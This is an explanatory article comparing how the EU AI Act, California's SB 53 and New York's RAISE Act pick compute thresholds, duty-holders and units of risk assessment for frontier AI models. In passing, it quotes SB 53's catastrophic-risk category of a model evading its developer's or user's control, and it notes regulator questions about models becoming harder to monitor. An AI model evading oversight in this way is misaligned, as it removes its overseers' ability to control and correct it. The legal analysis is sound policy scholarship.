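# What the EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Assess: Models, Systems or Developers

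## What are these laws, and what can a law take as its unit?

The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place safety duties on companies that develop the most capable AI models. The details differ, but a covered company must generally look for ways its AI could cause very large harm, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. It must also document how it limits those risks and report certain accidents to a public authority.

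Anyone drafting such a law has to decide whether the company must examine the trained model by itself, the products that people build from it, or everything the company does with its models. A law limited to the model may not cover a danger that appears only in the finished product.

### From a model to an agent

A model is a very large file of numbers, produced by training, that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The company that trains it is the developer, which the AI Act calls the "provider". Suppose a retailer buys access to a developer's model through an interface that lets the retailer's software send text to the model over the internet and get text back. The retailer writes instructions for the model, connects it to the order database and lets it pay refunds. The retailer also adds a second, cheaper model from another developer, which reads each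 complaint and passes a short summary to the first.

The retailer now has an AI system, meaning a working tool made of one or more models plus other software. The system is also an agent because it takes actions over several steps: it looks up an order, decides on a refund and pays it. The retailer is downstream of both developers. Under the AI Act, it is a downstream provider because it builds a system on someone else's model, and a deployer because it uses that system in its business. These two roles are often held by separate firms. For example, a software company might build the agent and rent it to a hundred shops.

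Suppose the summaries sometimes leave out the customer's remark that the parcel did arrive, and the agent pays out thousands of refunds it shouldn't. The first developer had tested its model on full complaints, and the model did fine. The second developer had tested its summaries, and they were good by ordinary standards. Neither test was wrong, but the losses came from combining the model with the summaries and from giving the agent a payment tool. Only the retailer was in a position to test the combination or the tool. Mistaken refunds are far less serious than the harms these laws deal with, but the same thing could happen with an agent that has access to a power company's network.

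Regulators know about agents, but the AI Act has no separate category for them. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists agents among the tools that companies build on general-purpose models. In its answers to common questions, the Commission has promised to monitor agents and, "if need be", to consider strategies for their risks. It has also invited bids for work on evaluating their safety and security.

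### Four choices inside one phrase

People often say that a law "regulates models" or "regulates developers". That phrase runs together four choices:

1. The trigger is the fact that brings a model or company under the law. It might be the amount of computing power used in training, or a company's revenue.
2. The duty-holder is the person or company that must carry out the obligations, and that pays the fine for failing to.
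3. The unit of assessment is the thing whose risk the duty-holder must examine.
4. The harm that counts is the kind and size of injury the law is concerned with, together with how closely that injury must trace back to the AI.

In the retailer's case, the trigger could be the computing power used to develop the first model, which is a fact about a model. The duty-holder would then be that model's developer, and the retailer might owe nothing. The unit of assessment would still be open, because a legislature could require the developer to test the model alone, to test it with the kinds of tools retailers attach to it, or to review all of the developer's activities, including what its staff do with the model before release. Under a statute about mass casualties, a wrong refund would not count as a relevant harm, but an attack on a hospital's computers might.

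One law may answer each of these questions differently, so one answer can't be inferred from another. A threshold based on training doesn't show that the developer may test the model in isolation, and a fine on a company doesn't show that anyone has to examine the company as a whole. The headline of Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, mixes two of the four questions, because the Commission inspects a model but fines a provider.

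### The European instruments

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies directly in every member state. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Much of it concerns AI systems, which it sorts by use into levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, a small top tier. The chapter's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

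The European Commission could not enforce the model chapter during the chapter's first year. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it exercises them through its AI Office. According to the Commission, the Office can request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. These powers apply to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Commission says its first choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and it keeps the formal powers for cases when dialogue isn't enough.

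As of late 2026, the Act is further along in regulating models than systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that a package of amendments known as the AI Omnibus delayed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the amendments were still under negotiation, notes that the delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over model providers.

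The retailer's agent would probably not count as high-risk anyway. The main requirement today would be that it tell customers they are talking to a machine. A national authority would check this, while the AI Office supervised the underlying model. If the model's developer itself sold the agent, the AI Office would supervise both the agent and the model. The developer must also document certain information for firms that build on its model, and those firms can use an AI Office channel to report a developer they think is breaking the rules.

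Article 55 is short, and the detail on how to meet it is in a voluntary document, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, dated 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter concerns models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, because the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that it is adequate for that purpose. The Code adds no duties for companies that don't sign, but they must still comply with the Act and show this some other way.

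Euronews (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI for the Safety and Security chapter only. Meta refused to sign, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the list. The Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" of the most advanced models have signed.

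The Commission also published guidelines in July 2025 on how it interprets the model chapter, including who counts as a provider and when a changed model becomes a new one. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But a provider would be unwise to ignore them, because the Commission also enforces the Act.

### The American statutes

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California statute. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) records final votes of 59 to 7 in the Assembly and 29 to 8 in the Senate, and the governor's approval on 29 September 2025. It has been in force since 1 January 2026 and is the only American frontier statute that developers already have to obey. The developers' duties are in the state's Business and Professions Code, and protections for employees who raise concerns are in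 its Labor Code. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment brought it much closer to California's, but Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes some remaining differences, such as the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Penalties under the New York act run up to 1 million dollars for a first violation and 3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules, so what developers must hand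 over may change.

Illinois has since joined them with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as following the same template as the other two, with nearly the same definitions. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and to undergo audits do not begin until 2028.

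Those yearly audits by independent outsiders are the main novelty, but law firms describe them differently. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls them safety audits of frontier models, while Davis Wright Tremaine says the auditor examines whether a large developer is complying with the act. An auditor could establish that a company had followed every step of its own procedures without testing a model. The second description is more detailed and probably safer to rely on. If it is right, the audits assess the company's conduct.

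### The first EU enforcement steps

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the letters were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. The requests followed a series of hacking incidents that summer involving AI models from several large developers.

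Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outside, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Separate requests to more than 30 firms dealt with copyright. The Commission sent no safety questions to some leading developers because it had already been talking closely with them for months. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine.

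Virkkunen's account is not the full questionnaire, but it shows that the first enforcement step under a chapter about models already went beyond the model file. Protection against theft depends on how a company runs its buildings and computers, and monitoring after release concerns the model while customers are using it. However, none of the topics Virkkunen listed was how a model behaves inside another firm's product.

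The Commission has since sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to a spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the two companies changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter to EU leaders, also covered in the newsletter, civil society groups argue that the strictest duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check those declarations.

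### Could federal law override the states?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Justice Department then joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act, the only state law the order singled out, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That act concerned AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. Colorado replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

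The White House published a framework for legislation in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (29 November 2026) notes that none of these is a statute. An executive order can start lawsuits and withhold some federal money, but it can't repeal SB 53.

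The leading bill in Congress to limit state regulation of AI developers is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to committee the same day. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, the areas that make up most of the three state laws. It would also use a different trigger from those laws. According to Obernolte's office, coverage would depend on how much a developer spends on AI research and development, which is a fact about the company.

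Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). But Democrats won both chambers in November, and Trahan now wants a federal floor, which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

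## Do the laws regulate a model or a company?

All three laws set thresholds based on training compute, the total number of additions and multiplications, called floating-point operations (FLOP), used to train a model. The AI Act puts its strictest model duties on models above 10^25 FLOP. California and New York set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. In the EU the duties then depend on the model, while in the two states a company that trains a model above the threshold becomes a "frontier developer", and how much it has to do depends on its revenue.

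### Two tiers of model in the EU

The AI Act defines an AI system but not an AI model. Point 63 of *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a "general-purpose AI model". Such a model must display "significant generality", perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and be suitable for building into many different systems. The definition applies however the company puts the model on the market. It excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

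That exception is narrower than it looks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service for others, or for internal processes that affect people's rights in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) also warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is out of scope.

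"Significant generality" is hard to measure, so the guidelines include a threshold based on training compute. A model is probably general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose 10^23 because the Act's preamble mentions a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as a sign of generality, and companies typically use about that much compute to train a model of that size on a large amount of data. If the threshold gives the wrong result, the classification depends on the model's actual abilities. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it does many things well.

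The Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Point 64 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. A model's status therefore depends partly on what other companies have built, and the Commission expects the standard to rise. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk.

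The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the July 2026 amendments left the 10^25 threshold unchanged. The Commission can change it, and must when necessary to keep up with the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it despite pressure from experts and governments.

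Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the firms that build on the models. The definition does not refer to the provider's size or how well it runs its business.

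### How a provider can contest the classification

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute passing 10^25 floating-point operations, or of learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. Providers reserve computers well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks start when the provider makes it.

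When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". The obvious argument is that the model isn't among the most advanced, which the provider can support with measured or forecast test scores and details of the model's size, design and training data. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its evidence must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument but the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

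In the European Commission's view, a model's classification depends on what the trained model can do, and the provider's safeguards matter only afterwards. Even if a provider says that its filters block every dangerous answer, the Commission considers that the model still poses the risk and that the filters are part of what the provider must do about it.

### How California gets from a model to a company

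SB 53 starts from the term "foundation model", which the statute's text in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, limits in three ways. The model's training data must be broad, its developer must have designed it to produce general output, and it must be possible to adapt it to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Unlike in the EU, developers can't rebut this classification. A foundation model trained with 1.1 x 10^26 operations is a frontier model and one trained with 9 x 10^25 isn't, however well either performs.

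A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started training a frontier model, and that has used or intends to use the required amount of compute. A company can therefore become a frontier developer before it finishes its model, even if it never releases it. Under the EU AI Act, a company must place its model on the market to count as a provider. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. The revenue doesn't have to come from AI.

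Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents, and it may not make false statements about catastrophic risk. Only a large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarize its risk assessments in the transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. The penalties also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that concealed an incident would be breaking the law, but the chapter doesn't let the attorney general seek a penalty from it.

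Even if the danger comes from the model, the legislature had a practical reason to consider revenue. According to its findings, it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law.

Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy or damage more than a billion dollars' worth of property, in a single incident. In that incident the frontier model must be doing at least one of the following:

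- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The EU ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, whereas California ties catastrophic risk to what a developer does with a model. The California definition directly covers careless storage of a model, which is a fault in the company's conduct. But it still depends partly on the model, because the incident must involve a frontier model.

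### Does calling a model a "system" widen SB 53?

SB 53 defines an artificial intelligence model as "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The AI Act uses almost the same words to define an AI *system*. Read literally, SB 53 might therefore count a retailer's refund agent, including its order database and payment tool, as a "model".

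That reading has some support in SB 53 but fits badly with the rest of the statute. The agent is machine-based and turns inputs into outputs, and courts must construe the statute liberally. However, to "deploy" a frontier model includes making it available for "combination with other software", which only makes sense if the other software isn't already part of the model. The definition of catastrophic risk also distinguishes a frontier model from other software that runs with it. Finally, a foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, and an order database isn't trained at all.

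Even if a court accepted the broad reading, the law would cover few additional companies, because connecting a model to a payment tool adds no training compute. The broad reading could matter for a product containing two models, each trained with 6 x 10^25 operations, since their combined total is 1.2 x 10^26. But the rule for counting compute refers to "the original training run" and to later changes to "a preceding foundation model", both in the singular, so adding up the compute of two separately trained models would be hard to justify.

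The definition might be more useful in a dispute over a developer's own chatbot, sold with filters and tools as one product, because a regulator could argue that the "model" includes the filters and tools. But that argument is a weak basis for a duty that the statute never states. The AI Act avoids the problem by using separate terms for a general-purpose model and a system based on it.

### New York's change of trigger

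New York's legislature originally defined a model differently. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the text that passed that June, defined it as an information system "or component of an information system", which fits a model inside an agent rather well. The bill's threshold for a frontier model was also different. Training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and the computing for the final training run had to cost more than $100 million at average US cloud prices.

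The bill also covered some models produced by distillation, in which a developer uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A model distilled from a frontier model counted as a frontier model itself if its own computing cost more than 5 million dollars, however few operations it took, so the bill would have covered some models much cheaper than the ones they were distilled from.

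Summaries of the bill differ on how the 5 million dollar figure applies. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* includes it in the definition of a large developer, as a minimum spend on a single model. The June text had no such minimum in its definition. It defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over 100 million dollars in total on computing to train frontier models. An earlier print from the New York State Senate covered distilled models regardless of cost, so some of the differences probably arose because people read different versions.

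When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it would place broad obligations on large-scale models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with California's definitions, nearly word for word. This removed the cost test and the distillation rule. Neither state's act now applies to a company that distills a rival's frontier model into a small one and trains no model of its own above 10^26 operations.

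The amendment also changed which companies count as large. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the move from computing costs to revenue as a narrowing. A young company that had spent 300 million dollars on training frontier models but sold very little would have been a large developer under the June text, subject to all of its duties. Under the amended act, it would be an ordinary frontier developer unless its affiliates had enough revenue to make it a large one.

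Unlike California's act, New York's applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities. Large frontier developers must also file a statement of their ownership and help pay for the office that supervises them. The penalty for not filing refers to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines. The drafters probably meant a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, since only those companies have to file.

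### Which operations count?

The European Commission devotes most of an annex to this question, while each state act has one sentence on it. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

A model's training compute includes the compute used to make some of its training data. Developers often train a model on synthetic data, which is data that another model generated. If the data isn't public, the provider must count the operations used to generate it, including those for samples it threw away. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts the operations for all 100. A provider that builds a model by merging the weights (the trained parameters) of several others must also count the compute used to train each of them.

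However, a provider that distills a very large model into a small one needn't count the compute used to train the large model. It must count the operations the large model used to generate any private training text, but these are far fewer. A very capable small model could therefore stay under 10^25 operations. The provider may also leave out the compute used for safety tests, for experiments that contributed only to its staff's knowledge, and for training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during training.

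SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act count the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that worked. Neither statute mentions synthetic data, merged weights or distillation. A developer could argue that generating synthetic data comes before training and so doesn't count, and the text doesn't clearly rule this out.

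Cooley advises companies that fine-tune another company's frontier model to check whether the law applies to them. It probably doesn't apply to most of them, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, the required amount of compute. The Commission sets a lower threshold. As a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

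### A worked example

For many large language models, a simple formula gives the training compute:

C ≈ 6 x P x D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token: two when the model makes its prediction, and four when the training process works out how to correct it. Take a model with 4 x 10^11 parameters and 1.5 x 10^13 tokens of training data:

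C ≈ 6 x (4 x 10^11) x (1.5 x 10^13) = 3.6 x 10^25 FLOP

This is more than three times the EU's threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, and even a figure 30% lower, about 2.5 x 10^25, would exceed the threshold. So the provider must notify the Commission and take on the extra duties, although it could try to show that the model is no longer among the most advanced. The model is at little more than a third of the threshold in California and New York, so neither act applies.

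Suppose the developer then spends a further 7 x 10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.06 x 10^26 FLOP, which makes the model a frontier model in both California and New York. Its EU classification stays the same, and the Commission regards the provider's own further training as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The model only narrowly qualifies as a frontier model under the two American statutes. If the developer's compute estimate is 6% too high, the model doesn't qualify, and neither statute has a margin of error. Both statutes count computing "for" reinforcement learning, so the developer would probably lose if it argued that they cover only the compute used to adjust the model, and not the large share used to generate attempts at tasks.

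Under New York's June 2025 text, whether a training run was covered would also have depended on the price of renting chips. In one of its estimates, the Commission assumes a chip that can do 989 trillion operations per second but runs at half that speed. At that rate, 1.06 x 10^26 operations take about 60 million chip-hours, which cost more than $100 million only if each hour costs more than about $1.70. An identical training run a year later could have been exempt if renting chips had become cheaper.

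The developer's duties in the two states now depend on its revenue. If it took in 200 million dollars last year and has no affiliates, it must publish the short transparency report and report incidents, but it needs no safety framework and faces no civil penalty for failing in those duties. At 600 million dollars, it has all the duties of a large frontier developer. So does a laboratory with revenue of 40 million if its parent company took in 5 billion. A developer whose revenue first passes 500 million during 2026 becomes large on 1 January 2027, even if its model hasn't changed. A company with 100 billion dollars in revenue would have no duties under either act if it used no more than 3.6 x 10^25 operations to train any model. If these companies offered their models in the EU, they would all have the same Article 55 duties.

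By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It has to favor tests that a company can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify. Any change to the definitions is up to the legislature.

The table shows what triggers each law, who holds the duties, and what someone must assess. The entries in the last column are fairly loose for California and New York because neither state's law prescribes specific tests (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*).

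| Law | Trigger | Duty-holder | Thing assessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose model | Significant generality, with 10^23 FLOP as an indicator | Provider | No systemic-risk assessment; the provider documents the model |
| AI Act, model with systemic risk | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Provider | Systemic risks of each model |
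| SB 53 | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations; for most duties, also revenue above $500 million | Frontier developer; for most duties, large frontier developer | Catastrophic risks from the large developer's frontier models, including its internal use of them |
| RAISE Act as amended (from 1 January 2027) | As in SB 53, for models with a link to New York | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 |
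| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 (since replaced) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or distillation from such a model at a cost above $5 million | Large developer, with over $100 million in total computing costs for frontier models | Whether a frontier model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |

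## Do the number of users and the tools a model can reach matter?

A model's number of users and its access to tools can matter under the EU AI Act, although lawyers disagree about how much. Neither factor brings a model under California's or New York's law.

Besides the automatic 10^25 presumption, Article 51(1)(b) lets the European Commission place a general-purpose model in the AI Act's top tier by an individual decision, called a designation. The Commission must find that the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel, which it describes as an advisory body of 60 independent experts.

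The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of the designation. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but according to the European Commission it needs "objective, detailed and new reasons", and if the request fails it must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission also notes in its guidelines that even after accepting that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk, it can still designate that model later.

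### What the Commission has to consider

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation. Some describe the trained model, and others describe the setting in which people use it.

| Point | Criterion | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters | Model |
| (b) | Quality or size of the training data | Model |
| (c) | Training compute, or a substitute such as estimated cost, time or energy | Model |
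| (d) | Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Model |
| (e) | Benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, including adaptability to new tasks | Model |
| (e), continued | Autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Partly the setting |
| (f) | Impact on the EU market due to reach, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Setting |
| (g) | Number of registered end-users | Setting |

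A designation need not depend on how many people use a model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a model for designing proteins, even though its training compute is below the threshold. The argument relies on point (d), which mentions biological sequences, and on the possibility that ESM3 might help with some of the steps towards a biological threat. It may be harder to show that ESM3 is eligible for designation, because the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model for designing proteins may be too narrow to count as one.

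Point (e) is a criterion about capability, but it includes "the tools it has access to". Connecting a model to a web browser or a payment tool greatly changes what it can do without changing its weights. The European Commission writes in its answers about AI agents that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation.

The annex doesn't specify whose tools count. A model that its developer sells with a built-in browser clearly has access to one. The retailer's refund tool is a harder case, because the developer may not know it exists. The Commission's guidelines advise providers who contest a classification to describe the model's "expected tool use", which suggests that tools count if the developer can foresee them. Payment tools in general would probably meet that test, even if this particular one might not.

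### Counting users

The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once it reaches 10,000 registered business users, but it doesn't presume that the model poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, a designation should rest on an overall assessment of the criteria, so the number of business users can't decide it alone. The Act has no equivalent threshold for consumers, so a chatbot with 50 million registered users and no business customers would not trigger the presumption of high market impact.

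The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, sets a much higher user threshold. It places its systemic-risk duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, 2025). These duties apply regardless of how technically advanced the service is.

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a regulator might count a model's users. The study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, doesn't represent the Commission's position. It counts people who interact with a model directly, so someone who only reads an AI-written article isn't a user.

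A developer's customer list can badly undercount such people. The retailer has one account with the developer, even if a million shoppers talk to its agent. Röttger and colleagues therefore propose monthly reports from every company that gives people access to a model and has enough users. Each company would report how many of its users sent the model more than some small number of requests, and the regulator would add up the counts for each model. This would also work for models that anyone can download, whose developers may have no registered users. Röttger and colleagues reject download counts, which don't measure use, and surveys, because people often don't know which model they are talking to.

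They expect a sensible reporting threshold to be in the thousands of users and to cover hundreds of companies. They suggest a figure in the millions for reach to count towards systemic risk, far above the Act's 10,000 business users. They leave open whether the Act allows anyone to demand these reports.

### Can a widely used but less capable model qualify?

The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk makes it doubtful that a large number of users is enough by itself. Article 3(65) mentions reach, but the risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, which only the most advanced models have. On a strict reading, a model two years behind the frontier has no systemic risks, however many people use it.

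However, Article 51(1)(b) covers models with equivalent capabilities "or an impact". Those words, and the instruction that the Commission count users, would be hard to explain if capability were always necessary. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also treats capabilities and impact as alternatives.

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs in its preamble, don't resolve the conflict. According to Recital 110, quoted in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), systemic risk increases with both capabilities and reach. Recital 111 attributes systemic risks to particularly high capabilities, but the same sentence treats a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Courts can use recitals to interpret an article but not to override it.

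Hacker and colleagues conclude that high-impact capabilities are necessary. Much depends on the word "specific", and they consider three meanings:

- The whole category of risk exists only in the most advanced models. This would exclude a great deal, since older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation.
- The level of risk, meaning the probability of harm combined with its severity, is significantly higher in the most advanced models.
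- The risk comes from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models share them. This would include almost anything that follows from generating text, such as false statements and discrimination.

They think the meaning based on the level of risk fits the Act best. Strangely, this meaning implies that a danger that is equally bad in old and new models isn't systemic, even if it is very bad. For example, a chatbot's political slant wouldn't count as systemic if frontier models were just as slanted.

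Hacker and colleagues object to this result, pointing to image models well behind the frontier that people have used to make fake nude pictures. They also object that a model can lose its status when competitors overtake it, even though the same people still use it in the same way. They would define systemic risk without reference to the frontier and state separately which models carry the extra duties. That seems to me the right way to draft the rules, whatever the duties should cover.

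The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter also put capability first. Their statement appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They assumed while drafting that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the chapter's duties, and they asked the Commission to make clear that those duties cover only risks specific to the frontier.

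Röttger and colleagues think the Act allows the Commission to take reach into account, as one factor among several. They are concerned about gradual harms. A chatbot might tend to argue against AI regulation, repeat gender stereotypes in stories or mislead people about climate change. One such answer hardly matters, but millions of them could shift what a society believes. They accept that reach alone is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but they consider it almost certain that ordinary use is already causing these gradual harms.

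The European Commission's guidelines describe systemic risks as specific to the most advanced models, but in its published answers to questions, the Commission writes that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks "through reach, scalability, or scaffolding". Scaffolding is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. The Commission also lists the number of users among the grounds for designating a model as having an equivalent impact.

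The broader reading of the power to designate is stronger, because the narrow one makes the words "or an impact" almost redundant. But the broader reading creates a problem after designation. A designated provider must assess the model's systemic risks, and Article 3(65) still ties those risks to high-impact capabilities. The provider of a popular but mediocre chatbot might therefore accept the designation and then correctly report that it had found no systemic risks. The Court of Justice could avoid this by reading the definition more loosely, but the Commission would be taking a legal risk if it relied on reach alone.

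### Has the Commission designated any model?

The European Commission does not appear to have designated a model on these grounds so far. Its update *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November 2026, covers the first enforcement actions and the panel's plans without mentioning a designation. The Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, so they have had little time to send a warning. They have contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, and have begun planning work on subjects including manipulation and "socio-technical risks".

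A designation should become public fairly soon, because Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though the Commission must protect trade secrets.

### Users and tools in the risk assessment

Once a model is in the top tier, its provider also has to consider the model's setting when looking for risks. For companies that signed the Code of Practice, Appendix 1 of its Safety and Security chapter gives the details.

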